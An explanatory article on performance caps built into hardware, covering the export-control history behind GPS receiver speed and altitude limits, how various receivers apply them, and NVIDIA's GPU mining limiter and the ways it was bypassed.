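# Performance caps built into hardware: GPS receiver limits and GPU mining limiters

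## What a built-in performance cap is

Many civilian GPS receivers stop reporting their position above a set speed or altitude, because export rules treat a receiver that works at missile speeds as military equipment. People who fly high-altitude balloons run into this limit. In the DIY Drones forum thread *GPS module for high altitude unmanned balloon*, one of them described a receiver that froze at 20 km, including its clock, and recovered only after the balloon dropped below 18 km. In February 2021, the chip designer NVIDIA announced a similar limit for a graphics card in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The software for its new GeForce RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and cut the card's mining speed by around 50 percent.

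A performance cap is a limit that a maker builds into a product, keeping its performance below what the hardware could do. GPS receiver limits and GPU mining limiters are both performance caps. A bypass is any method that restores some or all of the missing performance without the maker's permission.

A product that is slow only because its hardware is weak, such as a cheap card with few processing units, has no cap. A capped product can look the same from the outside, and it can take some work to tell the two apart. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) tested the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA made for miners and that sold for roughly $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021. It shares its core architecture with the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and its theoretical speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 12.63 trillion operations a second. Xing measured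 0.39 trillion, about 1/32 of that and close to the theoretical figure for an NVIDIA card from 2007. Following a blogger's suggestion, Xing then recompiled the test programs to avoid the "fused multiply-add", an instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step, and the same card reached about 6.2 trillion.

No hardware had changed, so most of the shortfall had not come from a lack of circuits. But when lost speed can't be recovered, the test doesn't show whether a cap or a missing capability is responsible. This was the case in 64-bit arithmetic, where the CMP 170HX ran at about 1/64 of its theoretical speed and Xing knew of no way to recover the rest. The memory, on which mining speed depends, ran at nearly the A100's full rate. NVIDIA thus slowed the CMP 170HX at much of what is not mining, whereas it slowed the RTX 3060 only at mining.

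Disabling part of a chip is a cap if the part works and salvage if it is defective, though the buyer gets the same card either way. For example, NVIDIA's cheaper mining cards had no display outputs, and Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, guessed that some of them might use chips with defective display circuits.

A rule that only forbids a use differs from a performance cap because it leaves the hardware's performance unchanged. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that customers have bought NVIDIA's gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI systems, in breach of the company's terms of service. Rules and caps often occur together, though. For example, makers who want to export GPS receivers without a licence program them to stay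 within the limits set by export rules.

### Where a cap can sit

A cap is easiest to add in the driver, the software on the host computer through which the operating system uses a device such as a graphics card. It is also easiest to remove there, because the owner controls the computer and chooses which driver to install. On the day NVIDIA announced its limiter, Smith and Cutress objected that miners had to break only one driver, which every RTX 3060 could then use. NVIDIA also could not cap the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the old driver.

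NVIDIA's data-centre cards can pass data directly to one another, while its gaming cards must send it through the computer's main processor, which is slow. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), only the driver blocked direct transfer on the RTX 4090 gaming card. In June 2024 Tiny Corp., a startup that builds AI computers, released a modified driver that restored direct transfer.

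Firmware is software stored in a device that runs its hardware directly. Changing it requires overwriting the memory of each device with a version from the maker or from an outsider who reverse-engineered the original. GPS receivers compute their position internally, so firmware is the natural place for a speed or altitude cutoff. In *High Altitude Firmware for Mediatek MT3329 GPS*, a hobbyist who had hit the altitude limit on a MediaTek receiver asked whether the forum could request different firmware for the module.

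A chip that requires signed firmware runs only code that carries the maker's valid cryptographic signature, while a chip without this check runs whatever firmware anyone writes to it. The maker computes the signature from the code and a private key, and the chip checks it with a matching public key. Changing a single byte makes the check fail. The check has to rely on something that nobody can rewrite. On recent NVIDIA graphics chips, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, that is a small program in read-only memory. It verifies the most trusted layer of firmware, which then verifies and starts the less trusted layers.

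To get past this check, an outsider needs the maker's private key or a flaw in the checking code. Older firmware that the maker signed before adding the cap or fixing a flaw also works if the chip still accepts it. Chip makers guard against old versions by recording a minimum version number in the chip, and NVIDIA's *bootloader ratcheting* documentation lists several kinds of firmware protected this way. However, the think tank CNAS warned in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that commercial versions of such mechanisms are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

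The minimum version number is stored in fuses, and a maker can store a cap there too. A fuse is a one-time switch in the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, a fuse bit burned to 1 can never go back to 0. NVIDIA burns some of its fuses on its own production line, and no software can program them afterwards. To undo a fused limit, an owner would have to alter the circuit inside the chip.

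That permanence binds the maker as well. A fuse can disable a block of circuits for good, but it cannot tell a game from a mining program, and the maker cannot revise it after the sale. A cap that depends on what the user is doing therefore needs software somewhere, and software is what people break. (A fuse that merely stores a setting for firmware to read is also no stronger than that firmware.)

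A maker can spread one cap over several of these places. Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for GeForce, told the press that the RTX 3060 limiter was "not just a driver thing". TechPowerUp reported that he described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware that was supposed to stop anyone removing the limiter.

### How a receiver finds its position and speed

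Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver subtracts the time a signal left the satellite from the time it arrived, then multiplies the result by the speed of light to get the distance. The satellites' atomic clocks are accurate to within three billionths of a second, according to NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, and light travels about a metre in that time. The receiver has only a cheap quartz clock, and an error of one millionth of a second in that clock would make every distance wrong by 300 metres.

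The way out is to treat the clock error as one more unknown. For a satellite at a known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance ρᵢ is

ρᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c·b

where x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, b is its clock error and c is the speed of light. That makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. As Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* course page points out, it can solve the equations afresh at every moment of observation, which is how it follows a moving vehicle. Altitude comes directly from the three coordinates.

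A GPS receiver measures its speed using the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency when sender and receiver move towards or away from each other. For a stationary receiver, according to Penn State's *Doppler Shift*, the shift is about +4,500 to +5,000 hertz as a satellite rises, zero at its closest approach, and about −4,500 to −5,000 hertz as it sets. The receiver can calculate the shift caused by the satellite's motion and subtract it, leaving the shift caused by its own motion and clock drift. On the main civilian frequency, one hertz corresponds to about 0.19 metres per second, so a receiver flying straight at a satellite at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) adds about 2,700 hertz. With four such measurements, the receiver can calculate the three components of its velocity and its clock's drift rate.

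A receiver therefore has its altitude and speed available even without a cap, and a cap can simply compare them with two stored limits. The cap also has to be in the receiver. Brian Weeden, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, notes that most satellite navigation signals are one-way broadcasts. Anyone may receive the civilian ones, so the operator cannot cut off one fast-moving user and still serve the rest.

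### Mining and hash rate

Until 2022 Ethereum used proof-of-work to decide which block of transactions came next in its shared ledger. Computers known as miners raced to find a number, the nonce, that gave a result below a target when they ran it through a fixed function with the block's data. That result is called a hash. Miners had no better method than trying one nonce after another, but anyone could easily check a winning answer. The winner received two newly created units of the currency and part of the transaction fees, according to *Proof-of-work (PoW)*, a page on ethereum.org. *Mining algorithms*, on the same site, explains that the network could adjust the target to keep blocks arriving at a regular interval.

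Hash rate is the number of attempts a device makes per second, usually given in millions (megahashes per second, or MH/s). A miner's chance of success is proportional to it, according to *SoK* (2021), a survey of malicious mining software. If a card makes h attempts per second and all miners together make H, the card can expect to win a fraction h/H of the blocks. Halving h halves the income, so NVIDIA could hope to deter miners without blocking mining altogether. Smith and Cutress reported that an RTX 3090, at 121 MH/s, had recently been earning about $15 a day, and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet.

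Graphics cards suited mining because they do many simple calculations at once, which made them much faster at it than ordinary processors. Miners of some other currencies moved on to custom chips that only mine. Ethereum's function, Ethash, discouraged this because each attempt read from a dataset of several gigabytes, so mining speed depended mainly on memory speed. *Blockchain Consensus Algorithms* (2020), another survey, explains that a custom chip would have needed as much memory as a general-purpose computer to keep up, which removed much of the financial reason to build one. Gaming cards already had large, fast memory.

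### What switches a cap on

Some caps are always on. Others are triggered by a measured value, such as speed or altitude, or by a recognised kind of work, such as mining. These two kinds of trigger fail in different ways.

When a cap depends on a measured value, the measurement is rarely the problem, but the maker's rule for acting on it can be wrong. The hobby site Society of Robots describes balloons that reached about 36 km but never exceeded about 50 metres per second. Under the site's interpretation, the limit applies only to a receiver that is both above 18 km and faster than 515 metres per second, so the balloons were well within it. Some receivers shut down anyway because their makers had programmed them to stop when either figure was exceeded. The MediaTek receiver was one of these, and in a test on a signal simulator it stopped producing output just above 60,000 feet (about 18 km).

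The opposite error, failing to block a weapon, is harder to fix. Rule-makers use speed and altitude as proxies for whether a receiver is guiding a weapon. A weapon that flies low and slow stays under both limits, so its receiver works normally.

A trigger that recognises a kind of work targets the purpose of that work more directly, but has to infer it from a pattern of calculations. Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, wrote that a processor maker can easily measure whether a chip is running above its rated speed, but that working out what a piece of software is meant to accomplish is "an entirely different kind of problem". Tallis expected the detector to flag innocent programs and compared the project to building an antivirus engine into a graphics driver. Another commenter, Butterfish, replied that mining is easier to detect than a virus, since a currency can change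 its algorithm only by splitting into an old coin and a new one.

Butterfish's argument is reasonable for Ethereum, whose miners could not individually alter the work, but it does not carry over to other coins. Within a day of NVIDIA's announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7 a Day Mining*, a YouTuber had shown the card mining other currencies at full power. The argument also does not carry over to work that users can rewrite freely. O'Gara and colleagues, considering how a chip might recognise AI training, expect users to add irrelevant calculations that obscure the pattern, or to split a job across several data centres so that no single site shows the whole job.

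### Whether a cap survives and whether it works

A cap works as long as nobody has a practical bypass. A bypass can be partial, as on Xing's card, where a compiler setting brought back half of the 32-bit performance but the 64-bit performance stayed locked. The number of owners who can use a bypass also matters, since a modified driver that anyone can download weakens a cap more than a laboratory attack on one chip does.

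A cap can work as designed and still not achieve its purpose. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately added a random error to the public GPS signal to keep adversaries from using it accurately. This was a degraded broadcast, not a cap inside a product, but it illustrates the problem. Weeden recounts that during the years the error was on, civilian users worked around it with corrections from additional stations, and the US Department of Transportation set up a programme whose signal could undo it.

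A more recent example is NVIDIA's H20 chip, which was designed to stay within American export limits on AI hardware. Gupta and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent had used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a model they judged to be state of the art when it came out in November 2024. Tencent's engineers used more efficient training methods to get more out of the performance they had, so they did not need to break into the chip.

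Judging whether a cap worked also requires knowing its purpose. NVIDIA presented its mining limiter as a way to get cards to gamers. Smith and Cutress doubted that it would make the RTX 3060 easier to find, because miners valued the hardware more than gamers did and would keep buying it. They saw a second motive in the mining cards NVIDIA announced the same day. These would let the company set a separate price for miners, and would not flood the used market for gaming cards when the boom ended, as miners' old cards had done before.

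## The export rules behind the GPS limits

American export law requires a licence to send certain GPS receivers abroad. Makers cap the speed and altitude at which their receivers work so that they will not need a licence, though no American export rule requires these caps.

Two departments issue the licences. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which covers military items and is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers civilian items with possible military uses. An exporter checks the Munitions List first and uses the Commerce list only if the product is not on the Munitions List, as Kim explained in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (2022), a Commerce Department briefing. (GNSS, or global navigation satellite system, is the general name for GPS and its Russian, European and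 Chinese counterparts.) A company that sells ordinary receivers wants them to stay off the Munitions List and fall in the most lenient part of the Commerce list.

### How civilian receivers got their own rules

Until September 1991, American companies needed an individual licence for roughly 50 to 60 percent of their GPS exports, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House. Manufacturers worried that foreign competitors, who faced fewer restrictions, were gaining an unfair advantage. Some began working together on the problem and formed a trade association, the US GPS Industry Council.

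On 1 September 1991 the Commerce Department drew a clear line between civilian and military receivers. Military receivers remained "munitions" under strict controls, as did encryption devices and null-steering antennas, which resist jamming by pointing a blind spot at the jammer. Civilian receivers became "general destination items" that companies could ship freely. The share of products exported without an individual licence then rose to 80 percent, according to Pace and colleagues. By the industry council's count, exports brought in 45 to 50 percent of American makers' GPS sales a few years later, so civilian classification was worth a great deal to them.

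Pace and colleagues cite the change as an example of close cooperation between the economic agencies and the Department of Defense. In the Gulf War earlier that year, the department had seen how useful civilian receivers could be to an army, as close to 90 percent of the receivers in use were commercial models. The new line therefore separated receivers by their features, because it could not separate them by whether soldiers would find them useful.

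Speed and altitude may not have been among those features at first. The Federal Register notice of 29 August 1991 that Pace and colleagues cite for the change has a heading about receivers with null-steering antennas, with no mention of either. The State Department's own list is a better place to look for these limits. GPS first appeared on it in 1992, according to the department's 2016 rule in the Federal Register.

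### Two thresholds and an "and"

By 2001 the line between the two departments was explicit. Under the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001), a GPS receiver belonged to the State Department if it met any one of four tests. Three of them concerned recognisably military equipment:

- receivers that could decrypt the military GPS signal;
- receivers built for null-steering antennas;
- receivers for unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kg over 300 km.

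The remaining test covered receivers designed to produce navigation results "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". A receiver that met none of the four tests fell under Commerce entry 7A994, a catch-all for navigation equipment, and was subject only to anti-terrorism controls.

A second version of the speed and altitude test came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement among states to restrict exports useful for missiles. Its members keep a common list of equipment, called the annex, and each writes the list into its own law. The American Code of Federal Regulations (2017) still reproduced parts of an older annex. Item 11 of that annex included satellite receivers that could provide navigation information at speeds above 515 metres per second and at altitudes above 18 km.

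These are the American figures in metric units, slightly rounded. A thousand knots is 514.4 metres per second, and 60,000 feet is 18.3 km. The wording differed more, since the Munitions List covered receivers "designed for" such results and the annex covered receivers "capable of" them. The heading of Item 11 also limited the item to avionics designed or modified for large missiles and drones, and a note allowed exports as part of a manned aircraft or a satellite. The American rule had no such heading, so it could cover receivers that weren't designed for missiles.

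Both versions join the two figures with "and", so the text supported the balloonists who argued that their slow flights were within the limits. A receiver that works at 2,000 knots near the ground is also within the limits, provided it stops working above 60,000 feet.

A maker could therefore keep a receiver outside the test by blocking results either at 1,000 knots or more, regardless of altitude, or above 60,000 feet, regardless of speed. The least restrictive cap would have blocked results only when the receiver was both above 60,000 feet and moving at 1,000 knots or more.

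The American wording leaves a little room for doubt about a receiver that shuts down only when it is both high and fast. Such a receiver might work at 25 km when moving slowly and at 700 metres per second when flying low. Someone could argue that it meets both halves of the test, because it produces results above 60,000 feet and above 1,000 knots, though never both at once. The annex makes this reading harder to defend because it treats the two figures as "operational conditions" under which one receiver has to work. It would be surprising if the drafters of the American text had meant anything else, but a cautious company could avoid the argument by making its receivers shut down at either figure. That may be why some receivers do so, although misreading the rule would produce the same result.

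### What a maker gains from a cap

A company whose receiver met the test could still sell it, but only as a dealer in munitions, which was expensive for a small firm. In 2014 the trade magazine Inside GNSS quoted Eric Hirschhorn, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, on the costs. Companies under ITAR paid the State Department at least $2,250 a year even if they exported nothing, and could owe a $250 fee on an item that sold for $200. The Commerce Department may not charge for licences. Hirschhorn was promoting a reform and presumably chose a striking example, but the annual fee alone gave even a company with few foreign customers a reason to keep its receivers off the Munitions List.

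The maker's customers had a stronger reason to want capped receivers. Under what exporters call the "see-through" rule, one ITAR-controlled receiver inside an otherwise unrestricted product, such as a commercial satellite, brought the whole product under ITAR. A buyer who chose an uncapped receiver could therefore lose the freedom to export a product worth far more than the receiver. Hirschhorn complained that controls of this kind led foreign customers to "design out" American parts.

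Some manufacturers set their limits very close to the legal threshold. *Appendix C Specifications*, from the manual for Garmin's GPS 150 aviation receiver, gives its top speed as 999 knots. No physical property of a GPS receiver would make it fail exactly one knot below the threshold, which suggests that Garmin chose the figure with the rule in mind. Because the rule covered only receivers that met both the speed and altitude conditions, the speed limit alone kept the GPS 150 outside it at every altitude.

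The State Department encouraged this kind of response by the way it wrote its controls. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014), it said it preferred to control articles by capability rather than end use, which it considered the better way to protect important technologies. For that reason, it refused to exempt amateur satellites. Under a capability-based rule, a company can remove the controlled capability instead of having to show who its customers are, as a rule based on end use would require.

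Capping a receiver's performance does not take it off the Munitions List if it was specially designed for the military. When the State Department revised the controls in 2016, a commenter pointed out that they would cover any such receiver, even one with no special military functions, and the department confirmed this.

The rules also do not specify how difficult it must be for an owner to remove the limit, either in the old American test or in the MTCR wording. If the limit is in ordinary firmware, it is easy to argue that the receiver is not "designed for" high and fast flight, but harder to argue that it is not "capable of" it when the owner can load different firmware. But makers have little commercial reason to exceed what the text requires, because stronger protection would cost money without making export any easier.

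### From 1,000 knots to 600 metres per second

In May 2014, after public comments, the State Department announced that it would drop the test of 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots from the Munitions List on 10 November 2014. It explained that the MTCR annex had already replaced those figures. The MTCR must therefore have switched to its new threshold before May 2014, while the American test was still in force.

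An act of Congress may explain the delay. The receiver test was in Category XV of the Munitions List, which covers spacecraft and related articles. A law for the 1999 fiscal year required the government to treat space-related items as munitions and took away the president's power to move them off the list. Congress restored that power in the 2013 defence act, and the State Department proposed its new Category XV the same year. The timing fits this explanation, though the State Department does not give it as the reason the test lasted so long.

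The new threshold went into the Commerce Control List, under entry 7A105. It covers receivers designed or modified for airborne use and "capable of providing navigation information at speeds in excess of 600 m/s", which is about 1,165 knots. It sets no altitude threshold. The change raised the speed threshold by about a sixth, but fast receivers no longer fell outside it just because they stopped working at high altitude.

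The table shows how the two tests apply to a civilian receiver for aircraft, depending on the cap its maker has set. "Controlled" means controlled under the Munitions List in the first case and under entry 7A105 in the second.

| What the receiver can do | Test until November 2014 | Test from November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Any altitude, up to 500 m/s | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Any altitude, up to 550 m/s | Controlled | Not controlled |
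| Any speed, up to 15 km | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Any speed and any altitude, but never above both old limits at once | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Any speed and any altitude | Controlled | Controlled |

A speed limit below 1,000 knots satisfies both the old and new versions of the American speed test, even without an altitude limit. An altitude limit alone satisfied only the old version. The test no longer includes the 18 km figure, so since November 2014 makers have had no reason under it to stop a receiver at that altitude.

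The new test also requires that a receiver be "designed or modified for airborne applications", so a car navigation unit does not meet it, however fast it can work. The rule is less clear for a general-purpose receiver module, which one customer may put in a van and another in a drone. Exporters classify their own products, and the State Department requires them to do so correctly. If it is unclear which department has jurisdiction, the only official way to settle it is to ask the State Department for a formal ruling. It is easier for a maker of cheap modules to cap every unit at a speed that none of its ordinary customers will reach.

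### Where the controls stand now

The speed and altitude test ended in 2014, though people often date the change to 2016, when the remaining controls moved. In October 2016 the State Department transferred satellite receivers from Category XV to Category XII, which covers fire control, imaging and guidance equipment, effective 31 December. The remaining controls applied to receivers specially designed for military use, for decrypting the military signal, for certain anti-jam antennas or for large missiles and drones. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce said in *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016) that the vast majority of civil and commercial equipment met none of these criteria.

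Kim explains that in Category XII the State Department uses the figure of 600 metres per second to mark which military receivers also fall under the MTCR. Military receivers are on the Munitions List regardless of the speeds at which they work, but for civilian receivers the same figure determines whether entry 7A105 applies.

This leaves three levels where the 2001 rules had two. The State Department controls military receivers. Commerce entry 7A105 covers fast airborne receivers without military features, which need a licence for any country that the Commerce Department's chart marks for missile-technology controls. The usual exceptions, such as the one for low-value shipments, do not apply to them. Ordinary receivers remain in 7A994. Receivers for satellites, which move more than ten times faster than the 600 m/s threshold, have a separate entry, 9A515.x. Companies can send these to 37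 allied countries without a licence, according to Kim.

In its half of the 2016 reform, the Commerce Department was supposed to take over control of receivers with adaptive antennas, which steer their blind spots automatically, but it forgot to update its list. It corrected the error two years later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018), which also wrote out the parameters of 7A105 in full. The bureau, which handles the department's export licences, expected the corrections to produce 12 licence applications a year. That is very few for the size of the receiver market. The figure covers only what the corrections added, but it suggests that few products have features that put them above the ordinary civilian level.

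The 2018 text also defines satellite navigation more broadly than the older rules did. The 2001 list mentioned GPS and Russia's GLONASS. Entry 7A105 now also includes Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou, along with regional systems such as India's NavIC and Japan's QZSS. A receiver that uses one of these systems instead of GPS is therefore still subject to the speed test.

The MTCR has continued to revise its own text. Murphy (2017) reported that members had modified the item on satellite receivers at their October 2017 meeting in Dublin. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) lists the same item, 11.A.3, among those changed in June 2023. Three neighbouring avionics items changed with it, which looks more like a shared rewording than a new threshold for receivers, though the list of changes does not confirm this. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex*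 (2024), dated 14 March 2024, changed only one item, in a different part of the annex. The European Union drew on that edition when it updated its own control list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). European makers therefore work from the same international text as American ones.

In 2016 a commenter noticed that the MTCR annex reproduced in the ITAR did not match the new controls. The State Department admitted in the Federal Register that it had last updated the section in 2006, and promised to remove it. The April 2017 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the section, with its figures of 515 metres per second and 18 km, two and a half years after the State Department had dropped its own version of the test.

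### Why people call them "CoCom limits"

Balloonists and amateur rocket builders usually call the two cutoffs "CoCom limits". CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a Cold War body through which Western governments agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. It kept three lists, covering nuclear items, munitions and industrial goods with military uses. It disbanded on 31 March 1994.

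It remains unclear whether any of CoCom's lists ever contained the limits of 1,000 knots and 60,000 feet. The American rules that did contain them suggest that they came from the MTCR. The Code of Federal Regulations printed the metric version under the heading of the MTCR annex, and the State Department cited that annex when it replaced the figures in 2014. The limits also fit the MTCR's purpose better. CoCom existed to keep technology from one group of countries, whereas a test for receivers that work at high altitude and speed is aimed at missiles, whoever builds them.

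The GPS limits may carry CoCom's name simply because it was the best-known symbol of Western export controls and engineers used its name for all of them. CoCom was still operating when the Commerce Department separated civilian from military receivers in 1991 and when GPS first appeared on the Munitions List in 1992. Even if the figures did come from an old CoCom list, they stayed in force for twenty years after CoCom closed because the State Department kept them on the Munitions List.

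## How GPS receivers apply the limits, and how people get past them

Export rules set the thresholds, but each manufacturer decides how its receivers apply them. Some receivers stop working when they pass either limit, while others stop only when they pass both. The difference matters mainly to balloonists.

### From satellite signals to a shutdown

When a receiver starts up, it has not yet measured how long each satellite's signal took to arrive or how far motion has shifted the signal's frequency. It generates its own copy of the satellite's code and tries combinations of delay and frequency until the copy matches the incoming signal, as Tschofen explains in *Evaluation of Commercial Off-the-Shelf GNSS Receivers for Nanosatellite Applications* (2025). Two control loops then maintain the match. One keeps the code aligned, which gives the distance to the satellite, and the other follows the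 carrier wave, which gives the Doppler shift. The receiver can apply the stored limits only after it has computed its position and velocity from these measurements.

According to Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, the Copernicus, a thumbnail-sized receiver module from the American company Trimble, stops giving out satellite measurements and positions when it computes a speed above 1,000 knots or an altitude above 18,000 metres. It then resets continuously until both readings are back within those limits.

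Withholding the measurements as well as the positions stops an owner from using the raw distances to work out the position on another computer, where Trimble's limits would not apply. The resets add a delay because the Copernicus has to find the satellites again, whereas a receiver that only hid its results could show them as soon as it slowed down. Trimble's 2006 data sheet, *Copernicus GPS Receiver*, gives start times of 9 seconds with fresh stored data and 39 seconds with none. Under "Operational (COCOM) Limits" it lists only the speed limit, so a balloonist who relied on it could have learned of the altitude limit only in flight.

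Trimble's SPS receivers, which are made for construction sites, follow the same logic. An earlier version of Trimble's *Legal information* for these receivers gave the limits as 1,000 knots or 18,000 metres. Trimble's *Legal information* (2026) gives the same altitude for the same models but raises the speed to 600 metres per second. Trimble adopted the speed in the newer American test but kept an altitude limit that the test no longer contains. It also tells customers that the Commerce Department requires performance limits in "all exportable GPS products", which overstates the rule. The company has little reason to revisit the 18 km figure, since construction receivers are unlikely to be used at that altitude.

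### One limit or both

Engineers who used these receivers noticed that many makers had applied stricter limits than the rules required. In a 2010 mailing-list exchange, a contributor called Björn wrote that many vendors had "chosen OR instead of AND". In *More from the obsolete gps file*, normn3ykf (2010) replied that finding a unit that worked above 60,000 feet was a matter of trial and error.

Even receivers from one maker could apply the limits differently. In *GPS at 60,000 feet*, McGaw (2013), a systems engineer on NASA's BARREL balloon project, insisted that the limits were "AND", meaning that a receiver cuts out only when it exceeds both the altitude and speed limits. McGaw reported using commercial Trimble units on scientific balloons at up to 120,000 feet (about 37 km). Either those units applied both limits together or the project had obtained them without the altitude cutoff.

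The Swiss company u-blox avoids the problem by setting its altitude limit higher than balloons fly. Its current data sheet for one module, *MAX-M10N-00B* (2025), gives operational limits of 80,000 metres, 500 metres per second and an acceleration of 4 g. The older MAX-M8 had a limit of 50,000 metres, and u-blox announced the higher figure for its next generation of chips in Heidtmann's *u-blox M10 ROM 5.00 Release Notes* (2021). Balloonists had hardly needed the increase, since McGaw put the ceiling for scientific balloons at about 38 km, and Paul, in *Question about ZED-F9P GPS implementation*, said the MAX-M8Q works on weather balloons "well over 30km" up.

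The speed limit is low enough to satisfy both the old American test and the new one, so neither test requires the 80 km altitude limit. That limit may only be the highest altitude at which u-blox is willing to vouch for the product.

Owners of u-blox receivers can also run into a limit unrelated to exports. The receiver rejects results that are implausible for the kind of motion it is set to. A table from a u-blox manual on ManualsHive gives a maximum altitude of 12,000 metres for the "portable" profile, 500 metres for "at sea" and 80,000 metres for the three airborne profiles. One airborne profile also accepts vertical speeds up to 20,000 metres per second, far above the data sheet's limit of 500, so these profile limits cannot be what enforces the speed cap. A balloonist who leaves the receiver on the portable profile loses the position fix at 12 km and may well blame the export rules.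 Paul advised choosing an airborne profile, which u-blox provides for this purpose.

Quectel, a Chinese manufacturer, set an altitude limit low enough to affect airline passengers. *LG290P altitude limit* describes how mag carried the company's LG290P receiver as a personal tracker and found gaps in the record of holiday flights, because the receiver stopped working at 10,000 metres and airliners cruise at 10,000 to 12,000 metres. Quectel's support staff replied that export controls concerned receivers that worked above both 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots, which would make the LG290P's lower limit unnecessary. They thought the hardware could probably go higher and, after checking with colleagues, emailed mag test firmware that met the request for a higher limit.

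The table shows how each version of the cutoff affects five kinds of vehicle. The "both" and "either" columns use the old limits of 18 km and 515 metres per second. The last column uses the speed in the current American test, with no altitude limit.

| Vehicle | Altitude and speed | Receiver stops past both limits | Receiver stops past either limit | Receiver stops above 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
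| Airliner | 11 km, 250 m/s | Works | Works | Works |
| Weather balloon | 30 km, under 50 m/s | Works | Stops | Works |
| Sounding rocket | Up to 81 km, 1,100 m/s | Stops, except low down and near the top | Stops until it is low and slow again | Stops, except at the start, near the top and near the end |
| Low-orbit satellite | 500 km, 7,600 m/s | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Cruise missile | Under 100 m, 250 m/s | Works | Works | Works |

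Only the balloon gets a completely different result depending on whether the receiver cuts off when both limits are exceeded or when either one is. The cruise missile flies no faster than the airliner, so no version of the cutoff affects it.

A sounding rocket, a research rocket that climbs steeply and falls back without entering orbit, can slow to below the speed limit near the top of its arc. *Flight Performance Evaluation of Three GPS Receivers for Sounding Rocket Tracking*, by Bull, Diehl and colleagues, describes a launch from Esrange in northern Sweden in February 2001. After its motor burned out, the rocket was climbing at 1,100 metres per second and moving sideways at 280. By the time gravity had reduced its total speed to 515 metres per second, it was climbing at √(515² − 280²), or about 430. An object rising at that rate coasts upwards by another w²/2g, where w is the rate of climb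 and g the acceleration due to gravity, which comes to roughly 10 km. A receiver that cut off only when both the speed and altitude limits were exceeded could have reported its position for the top 10 km of the arc, about a minute and a half, if it was still tracking the satellites. With a cutoff at 600 metres per second, the same calculation gives the top 15 km.

### What a fast receiver needs besides permission

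Removing the comparison does not guarantee that a receiver will work at high speed, because it also has to find and follow signals that motion has shifted. The shift that a receiver's own speed adds, when it moves straight towards a satellite, is

Δf = f₀ · v / c

where f₀ is the signal's frequency, v the receiver's speed and c the speed of light. The main civilian signal, called L1, is at 1,575.42 MHz. The formula gives the 2,700 hertz already mentioned for the old speed cap, and about 3,150 at 600 metres per second. The Esrange rocket's 1,100 metres per second gives about 5,800. A satellite in low orbit, at 7,600 metres per second, gets about 40,000.

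Because the satellites move, a receiver on the ground must search about 5,000 hertz to either side of L1. At the old speed cap, it would have to search only about 7,700 hertz to either side. In low orbit it needs about 45,000, the range that gave the most reliable tracking in Tschofen's tests with a signal simulator. A receiver that tries frequencies 500 hertz apart, a common spacing, has 21 to try on the ground and 181 in orbit, and it must test every alignment of the code at each one. The same circuits can do this, but finding a satellite from scratch takes about nine times as much searching in orbit.

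Once a receiver has found a signal, it can follow steady speed easily, but acceleration is harder to track. Each g of acceleration towards a satellite changes the received frequency by about 52 hertz every second. At the Esrange rocket's peak of 17 g, that is nearly 900 hertz per second. An engineer can widen the receiver's control loops to make them react faster, but wider loops also let in more noise. Acceleration is less of a problem for a receiver on an orbiting satellite than for one on a rocket, because the satellite accelerates at less than 1 g.

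The Esrange flight tested how much of this was due to the cap itself. It carried three receivers. The Ashtech G12, built for violent motion, served as the reference. The BAE Allstar was an ordinary receiver for ground use, modified only by turning off its altitude and speed limits. The Orion used the same chipset as the Allstar, but engineers at DLR, the German space agency, had modified its firmware to hold on to signals.

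With the limits disabled, the ordinary receiver worked at 81 km and at more than twice the old speed cap. During the unpowered part of the flight, its positions agreed with the G12's to within about 10 metres. It had trouble when the rocket accelerated or braked. Bull and colleagues report that it lost every satellite at lift-off, took seven seconds to recover the four needed for a position, and lost its position again for much of the re-entry. The Orion tracked at least five satellites throughout the boost, but its positions during that stage differed from the G12's by as much as 341 metres, compared with 44 for the Allstar. The team attributed this to mechanical stress on the quartz crystal that kept the Orion's time.

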